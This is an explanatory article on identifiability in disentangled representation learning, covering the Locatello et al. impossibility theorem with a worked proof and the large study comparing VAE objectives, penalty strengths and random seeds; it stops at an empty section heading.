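# When learned factors can be identified: the impossibility of unsupervised disentanglement and the conditions that lift it

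## Latent factors, disentanglement and identifiability

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover the separate quantities that produced raw data such as images or sound. A photograph is a long list of pixel values, but a few facts about the scene, such as where each object is, how large it is and how it is lit, account for most of the difference between photographs. A model that stored each fact in a separate part of its internal state would be easier to interpret and control than one that spread them across the whole state.

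Factor analysts met the underlying statistical problem decades ago, before deep learning, and signal-processing researchers took it up again when they tried to separate voices recorded together by several microphones. Neural networks later let researchers fit far more flexible models, and for some years it seemed that these might find the latent factors without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that observations alone cannot guarantee this.

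### How the data arise

Most work in the field assumes that data is generated in two steps. First, a vector of factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) is drawn from a probability distribution p(z). Then a mixing function f turns the factors into an observation, x = f(z). The factors are called latent because only x is observed.

A program could generate images of a single square on a black background by picking a number for each of three factors: the square's colour (z₁), size (z₂) and horizontal position (z₃). At 64 by 64 pixels with three colour channels, each image is a list of 12,288 numbers, although only three of its properties can vary. The factors are independent if p(z) = p₁(z₁) p₂(z₂) p₃(z₃). In that case, knowing the colour gives no information about the size or position.

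Some versions of the model add noise, so the factors determine only a distribution p(x|z) over images. The modeller chooses which sources of variation to treat as factors and which as noise. For example, in Color-dSprites, one of the artificial image sets that Locatello and colleagues used, each shape gets a random colour, which counts as noise.

### The variational autoencoder

The standard neural network for fitting such a model is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). It has two parts. The encoder takes an image and outputs a mean and a variance for each of a fixed number of coordinates; together these define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution q(z|x) over the factor values that may lie behind the image. The decoder takes a vector z and outputs a distribution p(x|z) over images. Training raises a lower bound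 on the log-probability of the data:

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term on the right is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from a z sampled from q. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q lies from a fixed prior p(z), normally independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Sampling z directly would block the gradients that training needs, so Kingma and Welling write each sample as the mean plus the standard deviation times a separate noise variable. After training, researchers usually discard the variances and use the vector of means as the representation r(x).

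### One factor, one coordinate

Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of disentanglement, but they generally share the intuition that a change in one factor should change only one coordinate of the representation. If the square grows while its colour and position stay fixed, a single entry of r(x) should change. In symbols, coordinate j of r(f(z)) equals h_j(z_π(j)), where π is a reordering of the factors and each h_j is an invertible function of one variable. The h_j need not be linear, so a coordinate can track the square's area rather than its side length and still encode only size. In an entangled representation, coordinates respond to several factors at once.

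An entangled representation can still hold all the information about the factors. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linearly mixed copy of the factors, which can get the worst possible disentanglement score even though a linear regression recovers every factor from it perfectly. The paper also distinguishes disentanglement from completeness, which requires each factor to be stored in only one coordinate. A representation that stored the position twice would be disentangled but not complete.

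### What it means to recover the factors

A statistical model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never give the same distribution of observations. Whether fitting a model to data alone can be expected to produce a disentangled representation depends on this property. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains the idea with coins. If a coin lands heads with probability θ, enough tosses reveal θ, so the model is identifiable. In the second example, a computer draws a hidden number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" whenever the number is positive. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean and standard deviation of 1 give heads about 84% of the time, and so do a mean and standard deviation of 10, so no number of outputs can distinguish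 the two settings.

Latent factors need to be unique only up to a class of harmless maps, since it doesn't matter whether size ends up as coordinate 1 or coordinate 3. Let a model consist of a mixing function f and a factor distribution p, both from a family the modeller has specified. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) states the definition as follows: the family is identifiable up to a class H if, whenever two members (f, p) and (f′, p′) produce the same distribution of observations, the map f′⁻¹∘f belongs to H. This map takes the factors in one model, renders the image, and returns the factors that the other model assigns to the same image. A smaller H gives a stronger guarantee.

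| Class H, from weak to strong guarantee | Form of the map | What the guarantee settles for the square |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | z′ = h(z) | The coordinates together determine colour, size and position |
| Linear map | z′ = Mz + b, M invertible | Each factor is a weighted sum of the coordinates, plus a constant |
| Rotation (or reflection) | z′ = Rz | As above, and distances between factor vectors are correct |
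| Reordering and rescaling | z′ = PDz, P a permutation, D diagonal | Each coordinate is one factor, in unknown order and units |

The guarantee in the top row holds almost automatically. If two invertible mixing functions produce the same images, some invertible map always links their factors, however thoroughly it mixes them. A guarantee up to a linear map or a rotation is stronger, but neither makes any single coordinate meaningful. Only the bottom row guarantees disentanglement. (The last two rows nest properly once every factor has variance 1, because rescaling can then only flip signs.) The ranking leaves out maps that reorder the factors and apply a separate nonlinear function to each, as when area replaces side length. These maps also keep the factors separate, and no method can guarantee more than this without restricting the mixing function.

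### Linear mixing as the model case

If f is linear, the theory is complete. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the linear case with the example of two people speaking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, so x = Az, where the matrix A depends on unknown distances. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for a matrix B such that the coordinates of Bx are independent. The scale and order of the voices remain ambiguous, because the recordings don't change if we double one voice and halve the matching column of A, or if we reorder the voices and the columns of A together.

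Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, established that invertible linear mixtures of independent factors are identifiable up to reordering and rescaling if at most one factor is Gaussian (as restated by Buchholz and colleagues).

An example with uniform factors makes the non-Gaussian case plausible. Two independent, uniformly distributed factors fill a square evenly. Hyvärinen and Oja mix them with the matrix whose rows are (2, 3) and (2, 1), which turns the square into a parallelogram with edges along the matrix's columns, (2, 2) and (3, 1). A plot of the data therefore shows the mixing directions as the edges of the parallelogram.

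Two Gaussian factors leave no edges to read. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and rotate them through an angle θ:

z₁′ = cos θ · z₁ − sin θ · z₂
z₂′ = sin θ · z₁ + cos θ · z₂

The joint density of the original pair is (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation preserves that distance, so the new pair has exactly the same density, and its coordinates are again independent Gaussians. If R is the rotation matrix, x = Az can also be written as x = (AR⁻¹)(Rz), so a different matrix and different factors produce the same data. For a rotation of 45 degrees, the new factors are (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2. If the original factors were size and position, there would be no basis in the data for preferring them to their scaled difference and sum.

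The same 45-degree rotation is detectable if the factors are uniform. With variance 1, each factor ranges from −√3 to √3. The rotated coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent. When the sum coordinate reaches its maximum of √6, both factors must be at their maximum, so the difference coordinate must be 0.

For smooth densities, Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof of the theorem, which takes only a few lines in two dimensions. A preliminary linear step, whitening, makes the observed coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1, after which the only freedom left is a rotation, apart from sign flips. Let g₁ and g₂ be the logarithms of the two factor densities. If the rotated coordinates are independent as well, the logarithm of their joint density is a function of z₁′ plus a function of z₂′, so its mixed second derivative is zero. Working out that derivative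 gives

cos θ · sin θ · (g₁″(z₁) − g₂″(z₂)) = 0 for all z₁ and z₂.

If θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, the rotation only swaps factors or flips their signs. Otherwise g₁″(z₁) must equal g₂″(z₂) for every pair of values, so both must be the same constant. A log-density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, so both factors must be Gaussian. A single Gaussian factor doesn't prevent identification, because the other factor's second derivative still varies and the equality fails.

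ICA algorithms use the same fact. Sums of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than their parts, so an algorithm can search for the directions in which the data look least Gaussian. One measure of non-Gaussianity is kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1 is E[y⁴] − 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian, −1.2 for a uniform factor, and −0.6 for the 45-degree mixture of two uniform factors.

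### Scoring recovery

When researchers know the true factors, as they do for artificial images, they can check how well a model has found them. The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, compute the correlation between every factor and every learned coordinate, then choose the one-to-one matching with the highest total. The score is the average absolute value of the matched correlations. It reaches 1 if each coordinate is a rescaled copy of a different factor. If rank correlations replace ordinary ones, it also reaches 1 when each coordinate is a nonlinear function of a different factor that preserves the order of its values.

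Intermediate MCC values are harder to interpret. After the 45-degree rotation, every correlation between an old and a new factor has absolute value 0.71, so the MCC is 0.71 even though the two factors are mixed as much as possible. A linear regression from the new factors to the old ones would still explain all of the variance (R² = 1), because R² measures recovery up to a linear map and is unaffected by this mixing.

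Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, found that correlated factors and small samples both inflate the MCC. Suppose the two coordinates are 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂, and the factors have equal variance. The MCC is 0.89 if the factors are independent and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, though the mixing is the same. With as many coordinates as factors and only two samples per coordinate, pure noise scored 0.83, because the matching step picks out the best of many chance correlations. This small-sample inflation becomes noticeable once the number of coordinates exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples. A test of a language model with 4,096 coordinates on a few hundred examples far exceeds that ratio.

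As a precaution when scoring features of language models against known concepts, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) selects the feature that correlates best with each concept on one data set, then measures the correlation on another data set in which the concepts vary independently of each other.

### Why more data does not help

Identifiability is separate from estimation error, such as the noise from a small sample. Its definition compares entire distributions of observations, which could be known exactly only with unlimited data, and assumes models that reproduce those distributions perfectly. Real training meets neither condition, but larger samples, better optimisation and more flexible networks can reduce the resulting errors. They cannot fix a failure of identifiability, which Hyvärinen and colleagues describe as a property of the model and not of any estimation method. Two laboratories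 with infinitely many observations could both fit the linear Gaussian model exactly, and one could report size and position while the other reported their sum and difference. Conversely, an identifiable model fitted to fifty images may still give poor estimates.

The ordinary VAE has the Gaussian problem because of its prior. Khemakhem and colleagues point out that if z is rotated and the first step of the decoder undoes the rotation, the distribution of images stays the same and only the inferred factors change.

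A trained VAE nevertheless returns one solution. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one solution over others that fit the data equally well. It can come from the network's architecture, an added penalty or the optimiser. The VAE's encoder introduces one by treating the coordinates of q(z|x) as independent for each image. A rotation generally breaks that restriction, so two solutions with identical image distributions can differ in the lower bound that training maximises. This explains why training settles on one solution, but that solution will correspond to colour, size and position only if the bias suits the data. Locatello and colleagues accordingly argue that assumptions about the model need matching assumptions about the data set. Assuming independent, non-Gaussian factors is enough to identify them when the mixing is linear, but independence is not enough when f can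 be any smooth invertible function, whatever distribution the factors have.

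## The impossibility theorem and its proof

Statisticians knew long before the first VAE that independence does not identify factors after arbitrary nonlinear mixing. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the argument to Georges Darmois, who showed in 1952 how to build, from any two observed variables, a new variable that is independent of the first. Locatello and colleagues used a different construction that starts from the factors instead of the observations and makes every new factor depend on every old one.

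### The Darmois construction

A growth chart illustrates the idea. Children's heights depend on their ages, but a child's height percentile among children of the same age does not: at every age, a tenth of children fall below the tenth percentile. Darmois did the same for any pair of continuous variables by defining

y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁),

which is the percentile of x₂, written as a fraction, among observations that share the same x₁. For each value of x₁, y₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its distribution is the same whatever x₁ is, so the two are independent.

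With d observed variables, the construction starts from y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁) and then takes the others one at a time, each time conditioning on all the variables already used:

y_i = P(X_i ≤ x_i | X₁ = x₁, …, X_{i−1} = x_{i−1}).

This gives d independent uniform variables. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes the procedure as a generalisation of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes a set of vectors perpendicular by removing from each one its overlap with the earlier ones.

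The new variables are independent and together determine x, so they meet every requirement that nonlinear ICA places on a solution, but they can still be wrong. Let the square's size z₁ and position z₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose we observe x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁. When z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, the construction gives y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)²/2 and y₂ = z₁/(z₁ + z₂). If a square of size 0.3 moves from position 0.2 to 0.6, y₁ rises from 0.125 to 0.405 and y₂ falls from 0.6 to 0.33. Linear ICA would avoid this mistake because it allows only weighted sums of the observations, and y₂ is a ratio.

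The choice of x₁ as the starting variable was arbitrary. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that we could start with almost any function of the data instead and build a partner for it, so any such function can appear as an independent component. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this outcome absurd. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues add in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) that the construction gives independent components even when the true factors were dependent. Finding independent components is therefore no evidence that independent factors produced the data.

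Assuming non-Gaussian factors makes the linear case identifiable, but not the nonlinear one. Applying the inverse cumulative distribution function of any continuous distribution to a uniform variable produces a variable with that distribution. The false components can therefore have exactly the same distributions as the true factors, whether or not those are Gaussian.

In *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999), Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing function. Buchholz and colleagues credit them with two general ways to produce false solutions, the Darmois construction and measure-preserving maps. Measure-preserving maps change the factors' values but not their joint distribution. Any such map of the unit cube turns one set of independent uniform components into another.

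### What the theorem states

The Darmois construction needs as many observed variables as factors. The images of the square have far more pixel values than factors, so a few of these values can fix all the rest, and the conditional distributions then collapse to single points. Theorem 1 of Locatello and colleagues avoids the difficulty because it concerns only the factors. (They call the map in the theorem f; the letter m avoids a clash with the mixing function.)

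**Theorem.** Let d > 1, and let z have a distribution P with a density of the form p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂) … p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps m from the support of z onto itself such that

(a) ∂m_i(u)/∂u_j ≠ 0 for almost every u, for all i and j;

(b) P(z ≤ u) = P(m(z) ≤ u) for every u in the support.

The support is the set of values the factors can take, and "almost every" allows exceptions with total volume zero. Condition (a) means that a small change in any one old factor changes all the new ones, which Locatello and colleagues call complete entanglement. Condition (b) means that the new factors have the same joint distribution as the old ones, so they are independent too.

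The theorem's strength comes from condition (b). Any invertible function of the factors could also describe the data, but most such functions would produce dependent factors, and a learner could reject them for that reason. It cannot reject the maps in the theorem this way, even if it knows the exact distribution of the true factors.

### The proof

The proof builds m in four steps. Let F_i be the cumulative distribution function of factor i, so that F_i(z_i) is the probability that the factor is at most z_i. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1.

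1. Turn each factor into a uniform variable: u_i = F_i(z_i).
2. Turn each uniform variable into a standard normal one: n_i = Φ⁻¹(u_i).
3. Multiply the vector n by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries: n′ = An.
4. Undo the first two steps: z′_i = F_i⁻¹(Φ(n′_i)).

The map m takes z to z′. Each step is invertible, apart from possible exceptions of probability zero, so m is too.

Condition (b) depends on the third step. After the second step, n consists of d independent standard normal variables. An orthogonal matrix preserves length, so it leaves their joint density unchanged, just as the rotation did for two Gaussian factors. The fourth step then returns each coordinate to its original distribution.

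For condition (a), the chain rule gives

∂z′_i/∂z_j = A_ij · [φ(n′_i)/φ(n_j)] · [p_j(z_j)/p_i(z′_i)],

where φ is the standard normal density and p_i is the density of factor i. The two ratios are positive for almost every z, so the derivative is zero only if A_ij is zero. The first, second and fourth steps treat each coordinate separately, which leaves A to do all the mixing.

For suitable matrices, Locatello and colleagues use Householder matrices, A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1. Such a matrix reflects space in the plane perpendicular to v, so it preserves length. Its diagonal entries are 1 − 2v_i² and its off-diagonal entries are −2v_iv_j. None of these entries is zero if every v_i is nonzero and no v_i² equals 1/2. To meet both conditions, they pick any α between 0 and 0.5 and set v₁ to √α and every other coordinate to √((1 − α)/(d − 1)). Each α gives a different matrix,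 and so a different map m.

The paper's appendix gives the off-diagonal entries as −v_iv_j, omitting the factor of 2, and Locatello's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, repeats the error. The proof still holds because it requires only that these entries be nonzero, but a matrix A built entry by entry from the printed formula will not be orthogonal.

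### A worked case with two uniform factors

Let size and position both be uniform between 0 and 1, and take α = 0.2. Then v₁² = 0.2 and v₂² = 0.8, so the diagonal entries are 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the off-diagonal entries are −2√0.16 = −0.8:

A = [[0.6, −0.8], [−0.8, −0.6]]

The factors are already uniform, so the first step changes nothing. For a square with size 0.9 and position 0.5, the second step gives n = (1.28, 0), since 90% of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.28 and half lies below 0. Multiplying by A gives (0.77, −1.03). About 78% of the distribution lies below 0.77 and 15% below −1.03, so the new factors are (0.78, 0.15).

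| Size and position | As normal values, n | After mixing, An | New factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.77, −1.03) | (0.78, 0.15) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (−1.03, −0.77) | (0.15, 0.22) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (−0.26, −1.79) | (0.40, 0.04) |

The first point stays where it is. From there, changing only the size changes both new factors, and so does changing only the position.

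We can also check directly that m preserves the distribution. For uniform factors, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives of m has absolute value φ(n′₁)φ(n′₂) / (φ(n₁)φ(n₂)), which equals 1 because n and n′ have the same length. The map therefore bends and moves small patches of the unit square without changing their area, so evenly spread points remain evenly spread. By contrast, applying the 45-degree rotation directly to two uniform factors made them dependent. Mapping the factors to normal variables before rotating them lets the theorem cover factors whose own distribution has no rotational symmetry.

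### From the theorem to the impossibility

Suppose one program draws z from p and renders the image f(z), and a second draws z′ from the same p and renders f(m⁻¹(z′)). Since m⁻¹ also preserves p, the two programs produce images with the same distribution. This also holds with noise, because if the first program draws its image from p(x|z), the second can draw from p(x|m⁻¹(z′)).

A representation that is disentangled for the first program is entangled for the second. Each of its coordinates depends on a single factor z_k. But m⁻¹ has the same form as m, with the transpose of A in place of A, so z_k depends on every coordinate of z′. The full argument has four premises:

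1. The learner sees only independent samples of x. Even with unlimited data, it learns the distribution p(x) and nothing more.
2. Any mixing function is allowed. If f is a candidate, so is f∘m⁻¹.
3. The factors have a density that factorises, so the theorem supplies a suitable m.
4. There is no reason to prefer one of the two programs to the other as an account of where the images came from.

The first three premises imply that two candidates produce the same p(x) even though each one's factors are completely entangled with the other's. A method that sees only x must behave the same way whichever candidate produced the data, so it fails for at least one of them. The fourth premise implies that nobody can tell whether that candidate is the true one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, contrast this with supervised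 learning, where even a method as simple as nearest-neighbour classification approaches the right answer as the amount of data grows.

The proof rules out guaranteed success, but a method can still succeed by luck. Even if its result varies with the random seed, no single run can be disentangled for both programs, so for at least one of them the method succeeds in at most half its runs. With two factors, any two of the maps from the proof also give new factors that are entangled with each other. Among k programs with such factors, the method's success rate is therefore at most 1/k for at least one, and k can be as large as we like.

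The first premise fails if the observations form a time series, and Hyvärinen and colleagues note that factors which are independent of each other across time lags satisfy many more constraints than the Darmois construction takes into account. Dropping the third premise, however, gains nothing. Locatello and colleagues proved the theorem only for independent factors but expected a similar result for dependent ones. Gresele and colleagues observe that the Darmois construction shows that no fixed prior is enough to identify the factors. The construction can turn dependent factors into independent uniform ones, which a map from the theorem then mixes. Reversing the construction restores the original distribution but leaves the values mixed.

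Because the theorem requires a density, it also applies only to continuous factors. The factors in the image sets that Locatello and colleagues used for their experiments are discrete, as Locatello notes in the thesis. The same problem arises for discrete factors if all values are equally likely. Let z₁ and z₂ each take the values 0, 1 and 2, and replace them with the remainders of z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂ after division by 3. This only shuffles the nine equally likely combinations, so the distribution stays the same, but changing either old factor changes both new ones.

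### How much was already known

One complaint about the theorem is that it states the obvious, and Locatello and colleagues partly agree. They introduce the result with the words "perhaps unsurprisingly" and say it fits what researchers in causality and ICA already knew, namely that infinitely many generative models can produce any given distribution of observations. Hyvärinen and colleagues call the theorem "a slight variation" on Darmois's construction.

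In reply, Locatello and colleagues point to the explicit construction of two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other. Earlier results showed that false solutions exist, but not how badly they mix the factors. In the Darmois construction, the first component depends on only one observed variable. Locatello's thesis lists four technical differences from Hyvärinen and Pajunen's result. In Locatello's setting, the observation may be a noisy function of the factors, it may have a different number of dimensions from them, the factors may have any density that factorises, and the map runs from one set of factors to another rather than from observations to factors.

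These are modest advances in mathematics. The second matters most in practice, because images almost always have far more pixels than factors. The theorem's influence came more from its audience, researchers who were publishing one VAE variant after another as a method for unsupervised disentanglement. The theorem implied that any success these methods had must come from something other than the data and the assumption of independent factors. According to the thesis, the project began with the theorem and first aimed to find out which inductive bias made the existing methods work.

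### Whether the simpler decoder must be the true one

A more substantial objection is that the second program is more complex than the first. It has to undo m before it can draw the square, which in the worked case means computing normal distribution functions and multiplying by a matrix. A learner that preferred simple decoders would choose the first program.

Gresele and colleagues develop a version of this idea. They call the rival solutions "non-generic" because m is built from the distribution functions F_i, which makes the rival's mixing function depend on the distribution of the factors. We would not expect this dependence in a physical process. The acoustics of a room, for instance, do not depend on what the speakers in it are saying. Researchers in causal inference call this independence the principle of independent causal mechanisms.

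The objection applies to the fourth premise and does not refute the theorem. A preference for simple decoders is an inductive bias, and it leads to the true factors only if the true program is the simpler one. The theorem does not assume this, since f can be any function. If the true program is the one that renders f(m⁻¹(z′)), the same preference selects the wrong factors.

Simplicity does not always favour one description either. Suppose a program draws rectangles by picking the logarithms of width and height independently from a standard normal distribution. The sum of the two logarithms is the logarithm of the area, and their difference is the logarithm of the aspect ratio. Divided by √2, the sum and difference are also independent standard normal variables. Each depends on both width and height, so the two descriptions are completely entangled. A program that takes area and aspect ratio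 as inputs is only a line or so longer than one that takes width and height, and people find both descriptions natural.

As the rectangle also shows, whenever the factors are Gaussian, the first two steps of the proof cancel against the fourth, and m is just multiplication by A. For the ordinary VAE, this is the rotation problem already described. The decoder usually starts by multiplying z by a weight matrix, which can absorb the inverse of A, so the entangled alternative needs no extra layers or parameters.

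Even if one decoder is less natural than another, a learner needs a way to measure this. The most general formal measure, Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces an object), is not computable. Gresele and colleagues examined a computable substitute from causal inference, which tests whether the mixing function stretches space most where the factors are most common. It compares two averages of the logarithm of the stretching, one weighted by the factors' density and one unweighted, and treats a difference as a sign that the function is tuned to that density. If the factors are uniform, the two averages are equal for every mixing function. The Darmois construction always yields uniform factors, so its false solutions pass the test.

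### Arbitrary models and real ones

The theorem applies to a learner that must handle any generative model. The images of interest come from a much narrower set of processes, so Locatello and colleagues say that disentanglement may be possible in practice. In their commentary, they repeat that the theorem does not account for the structure of real generative processes, and add that some model might naturally learn the true z instead of its entangled counterpart.

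Linear ICA shows how restricting the family of mixing functions can avoid the impossibility result. Comon proved that non-Gaussian factors are identifiable under linear mixing, which does not conflict with Theorem 1 even though the theorem applies to the same factors. If the factors are uniform, m is nonlinear, so f∘m⁻¹ is nonlinear whenever f is linear, and the rival falls outside the family that linear ICA considers. If the factors are Gaussian, m is linear and the rival stays inside the family, which is why Comon had to exclude that case. Hyvärinen notes in *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, that the 1999 paper with Pajunen itself proposed an identifiable version of nonlinear ICA, though it required a strong restriction on the nonlinearity. More recent work that some describe as overturning the theorem also drops the second premise, by assuming that the factors have orthogonal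 effects on the observation.

The two programmers also show why Locatello and colleagues ask for inductive biases on both the model and the data. A bias in the model can make training settle on one solution, but because both programs produce identical images, it settles on the same solution for both. That solution gives the right factors only if the data come from the program the bias favours, which is an assumption about the data that cannot be confirmed from the images. Structure in the data does not help on its own either. Even if the true mixing function is linear, a learner that allows every nonlinear function can fit the data equally well with the rival solutions.

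The theorem therefore cannot show whether the VAE variants of the time had biases that suited images. Locatello and colleagues investigated that question in the same paper by training more than 12,000 models.

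## How random seeds and objectives compare across 12,000 models

The VAE variants of 2017 and 2018 differ from the ordinary VAE mainly in a penalty added to the training objective. To test whether these penalties produce disentangled representations, Locatello and colleagues reimplemented six of the methods. They trained each method at six penalty strengths on seven image data sets, with 50 random seeds per setting, for a total of 12,600 models. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the other random choices in training. Every model had the same convolutional architecture, the same optimiser and ten coordinates, and trained for 300,000 steps.

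Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) extended the study to eight data sets and 14,400 models in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

### Six objectives and six scores

The six objectives fall into four groups:

- β-VAE multiplies the Kullback–Leibler term of the VAE objective by a number β. The tested values ran from 1, which is the ordinary VAE, to 16.
- AnnealedVAE holds the same term close to a target that rises during training, so that the network can take up one factor at a time.
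- FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise the total correlation, KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) … q(z_d)), where q(z) is the encoder's output distribution averaged over all images. It is zero when the coordinates are independent. FactorVAE trains a second network to estimate it, while β-TCVAE estimates it from each batch of images.
- DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II push the covariance matrix of the coordinates towards the identity matrix. The first does this for the encoder's means and the second for vectors sampled from the encoder.

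Raising β in β-VAE pushes the coordinates towards independence but also makes the representation less informative. This is because the Kullback–Leibler term that β multiplies, averaged over images, equals I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), where I(x; z) is the information that z carries about the image. The total correlation penalty was a response to this loss of information.

The study measured the results with six scores. All of them need the true factor values, so it used data sets whose factors are known.

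| Score | What makes it high |
|---|---|
| BetaVAE score | A linear classifier can tell from the representations which factor a batch of image pairs has in common |
| FactorVAE score | The coordinate that varies least within a batch reveals which factor the images share |
| Mutual information gap (MIG) | One coordinate carries far more information about a factor than the runner-up does |
| SAP score | One coordinate predicts a factor far better than the runner-up does |
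| DCI disentanglement | Each coordinate helps to predict only one factor |
| Modularity | Each coordinate shares information with only one factor |

Four of the data sets are versions of dSprites. The original shows simple white shapes on a black background, and the other three add random colours, a noisy background or patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*. Cars3D and Shapes3D contain computer-rendered objects, and SmallNORB contains photographs of toys.

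### Independent samples, correlated means

The penalties mostly worked as intended. Locatello and colleagues drew a sample from the encoder for each of 10,000 images, fitted a Gaussian to the samples and computed its total correlation. The total correlation fell as the penalty grew stronger for β-VAE and β-TCVAE. It was low on most data sets for the other objectives, except AnnealedVAE.

But users normally take the encoder's mean, not a sample, as the representation. As the penalty grew stronger, the total correlation of the means rose substantially for β-VAE and β-TCVAE and somewhat for FactorVAE. Only DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlated means directly, kept it low throughout.

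Sampled coordinates can be nearly uncorrelated even when their means are correlated. Suppose the encoder gives two coordinates the same mean, which has variance 0.1 across images, and adds independent noise of variance 0.9 to each. The sampled coordinates then have variance 1 and a correlation of only 0.1. A strong Kullback–Leibler penalty favours this kind of solution because it pushes the encoder's output for every image towards a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

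Uncorrelated means would not have been enough to rule out the theorem's false factors, because those factors are fully independent. In the extended study, DIP-VAE-I performed about as well as the other objectives on the six original scores.

### How much the objective explains

For each data set and score, Locatello and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a model's score from its objective alone. On average, this explained 37% of the variance. Using both the objective and the penalty strength explained 59%. The remaining 41% is due to the seed, because models with the same objective, strength and data set differ only in their seed.

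Locatello and colleagues concluded that seeds and hyperparameters (here, the penalty strengths) seem to matter more than the choice of objective. This is true of the two combined, which account for 63% of the variance, compared with 37% for the objective. The seed alone accounts for 41%, only slightly more than the objective.

The balance also varies greatly between data sets. Averaging the published figures over the six scores gives the following shares, which may not add up to 100% because of rounding:

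| Data set | Objective | Strength | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 16% | 60% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| dSprites | 34% | 26% | 41% |
| Color-dSprites | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 14% | 24% |
| SmallNORB | 65% | 18% | 17% |

On SmallNORB and Scream-dSprites, the objective matters much more than the seed. On Scream-dSprites, this may be partly because a single method, AnnealedVAE, performed poorly.

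The share of variance attributed to the objective also depends on which objectives are compared. Adding a seventh objective that always failed would raise that share without helping anyone choose among the other six. The overlap in scores between objectives is stronger evidence. On Cars3D, the six objectives' FactorVAE scores overlapped heavily, and a model with a lucky seed and a bad penalty strength often scored higher than one with an unlucky seed and a good penalty strength. Some objectives reached higher maximum scores on particular data sets, but none was consistently better than the rest.

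Locatello and colleagues tested six strengths for each objective, and they acknowledge that the best one may not have been among them. They took the ranges partly from the original papers and fixed them in advance, because adding values after seeing the results would have biased the comparison. The study therefore can't rule out that one objective would win if someone tuned it well. But tuning requires a way to recognise the better strength, and the study found no reliable way to do so without labels.

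The extended study weakens the claim about seeds. Its text repeats the figures of 37% and 59%, but the values in its table average 43% and 64%. That leaves 36% for the seed, less than the objective's 43%. Most of the change comes from one new measure, the interventional robustness score, which tests how little a coordinate moves in response to changes in factors other than its own. The objective alone explains about 70% of the variance in that score. Without that score, the averages are 38% and 60%, close to the original figures.

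The new data set, MPI3D, consists of photographs of a robotic arm, which partly addresses another criticism, that the study relied on toy images. Averaged over the original six scores, the objective explains 47% of the variance on MPI3D and the seed 31%. MPI3D and SmallNORB are the only photographic data sets in the study, and the objective mattered more than the seed on both. Two data sets are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that the 37% carries over to natural images. Locatello and colleagues also list other limits: every data set has a few independent, discrete factors with uniform distributions, and they tested only one network architecture.

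More recent, smaller comparisons suggest that sensitivity to the seed depends on the method. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the DCI disentanglement of β-VAE on dSprites ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 across seeds. DIP-VAE-II was also unstable there, while the ordinary VAE, β-TCVAE and FactorVAE varied little.

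*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) compared a new method with older ones over ten seeds. On MPI3D, the new method had an average FactorVAE score of 0.71, with a spread of 0.06 across seeds, while the FactorVAE models averaged 0.15 and the β-TCVAE models 0.18. On Cars3D, the spreads overlapped, with averages of 0.91 for FactorVAE, 0.88 for the new method and 0.86 for β-TCVAE. So the 2019 finding that objectives hardly differ applies to a family of similar VAE penalties. A larger change of method can matter more than the seed, at least on some data sets.

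### Where the scores disagree

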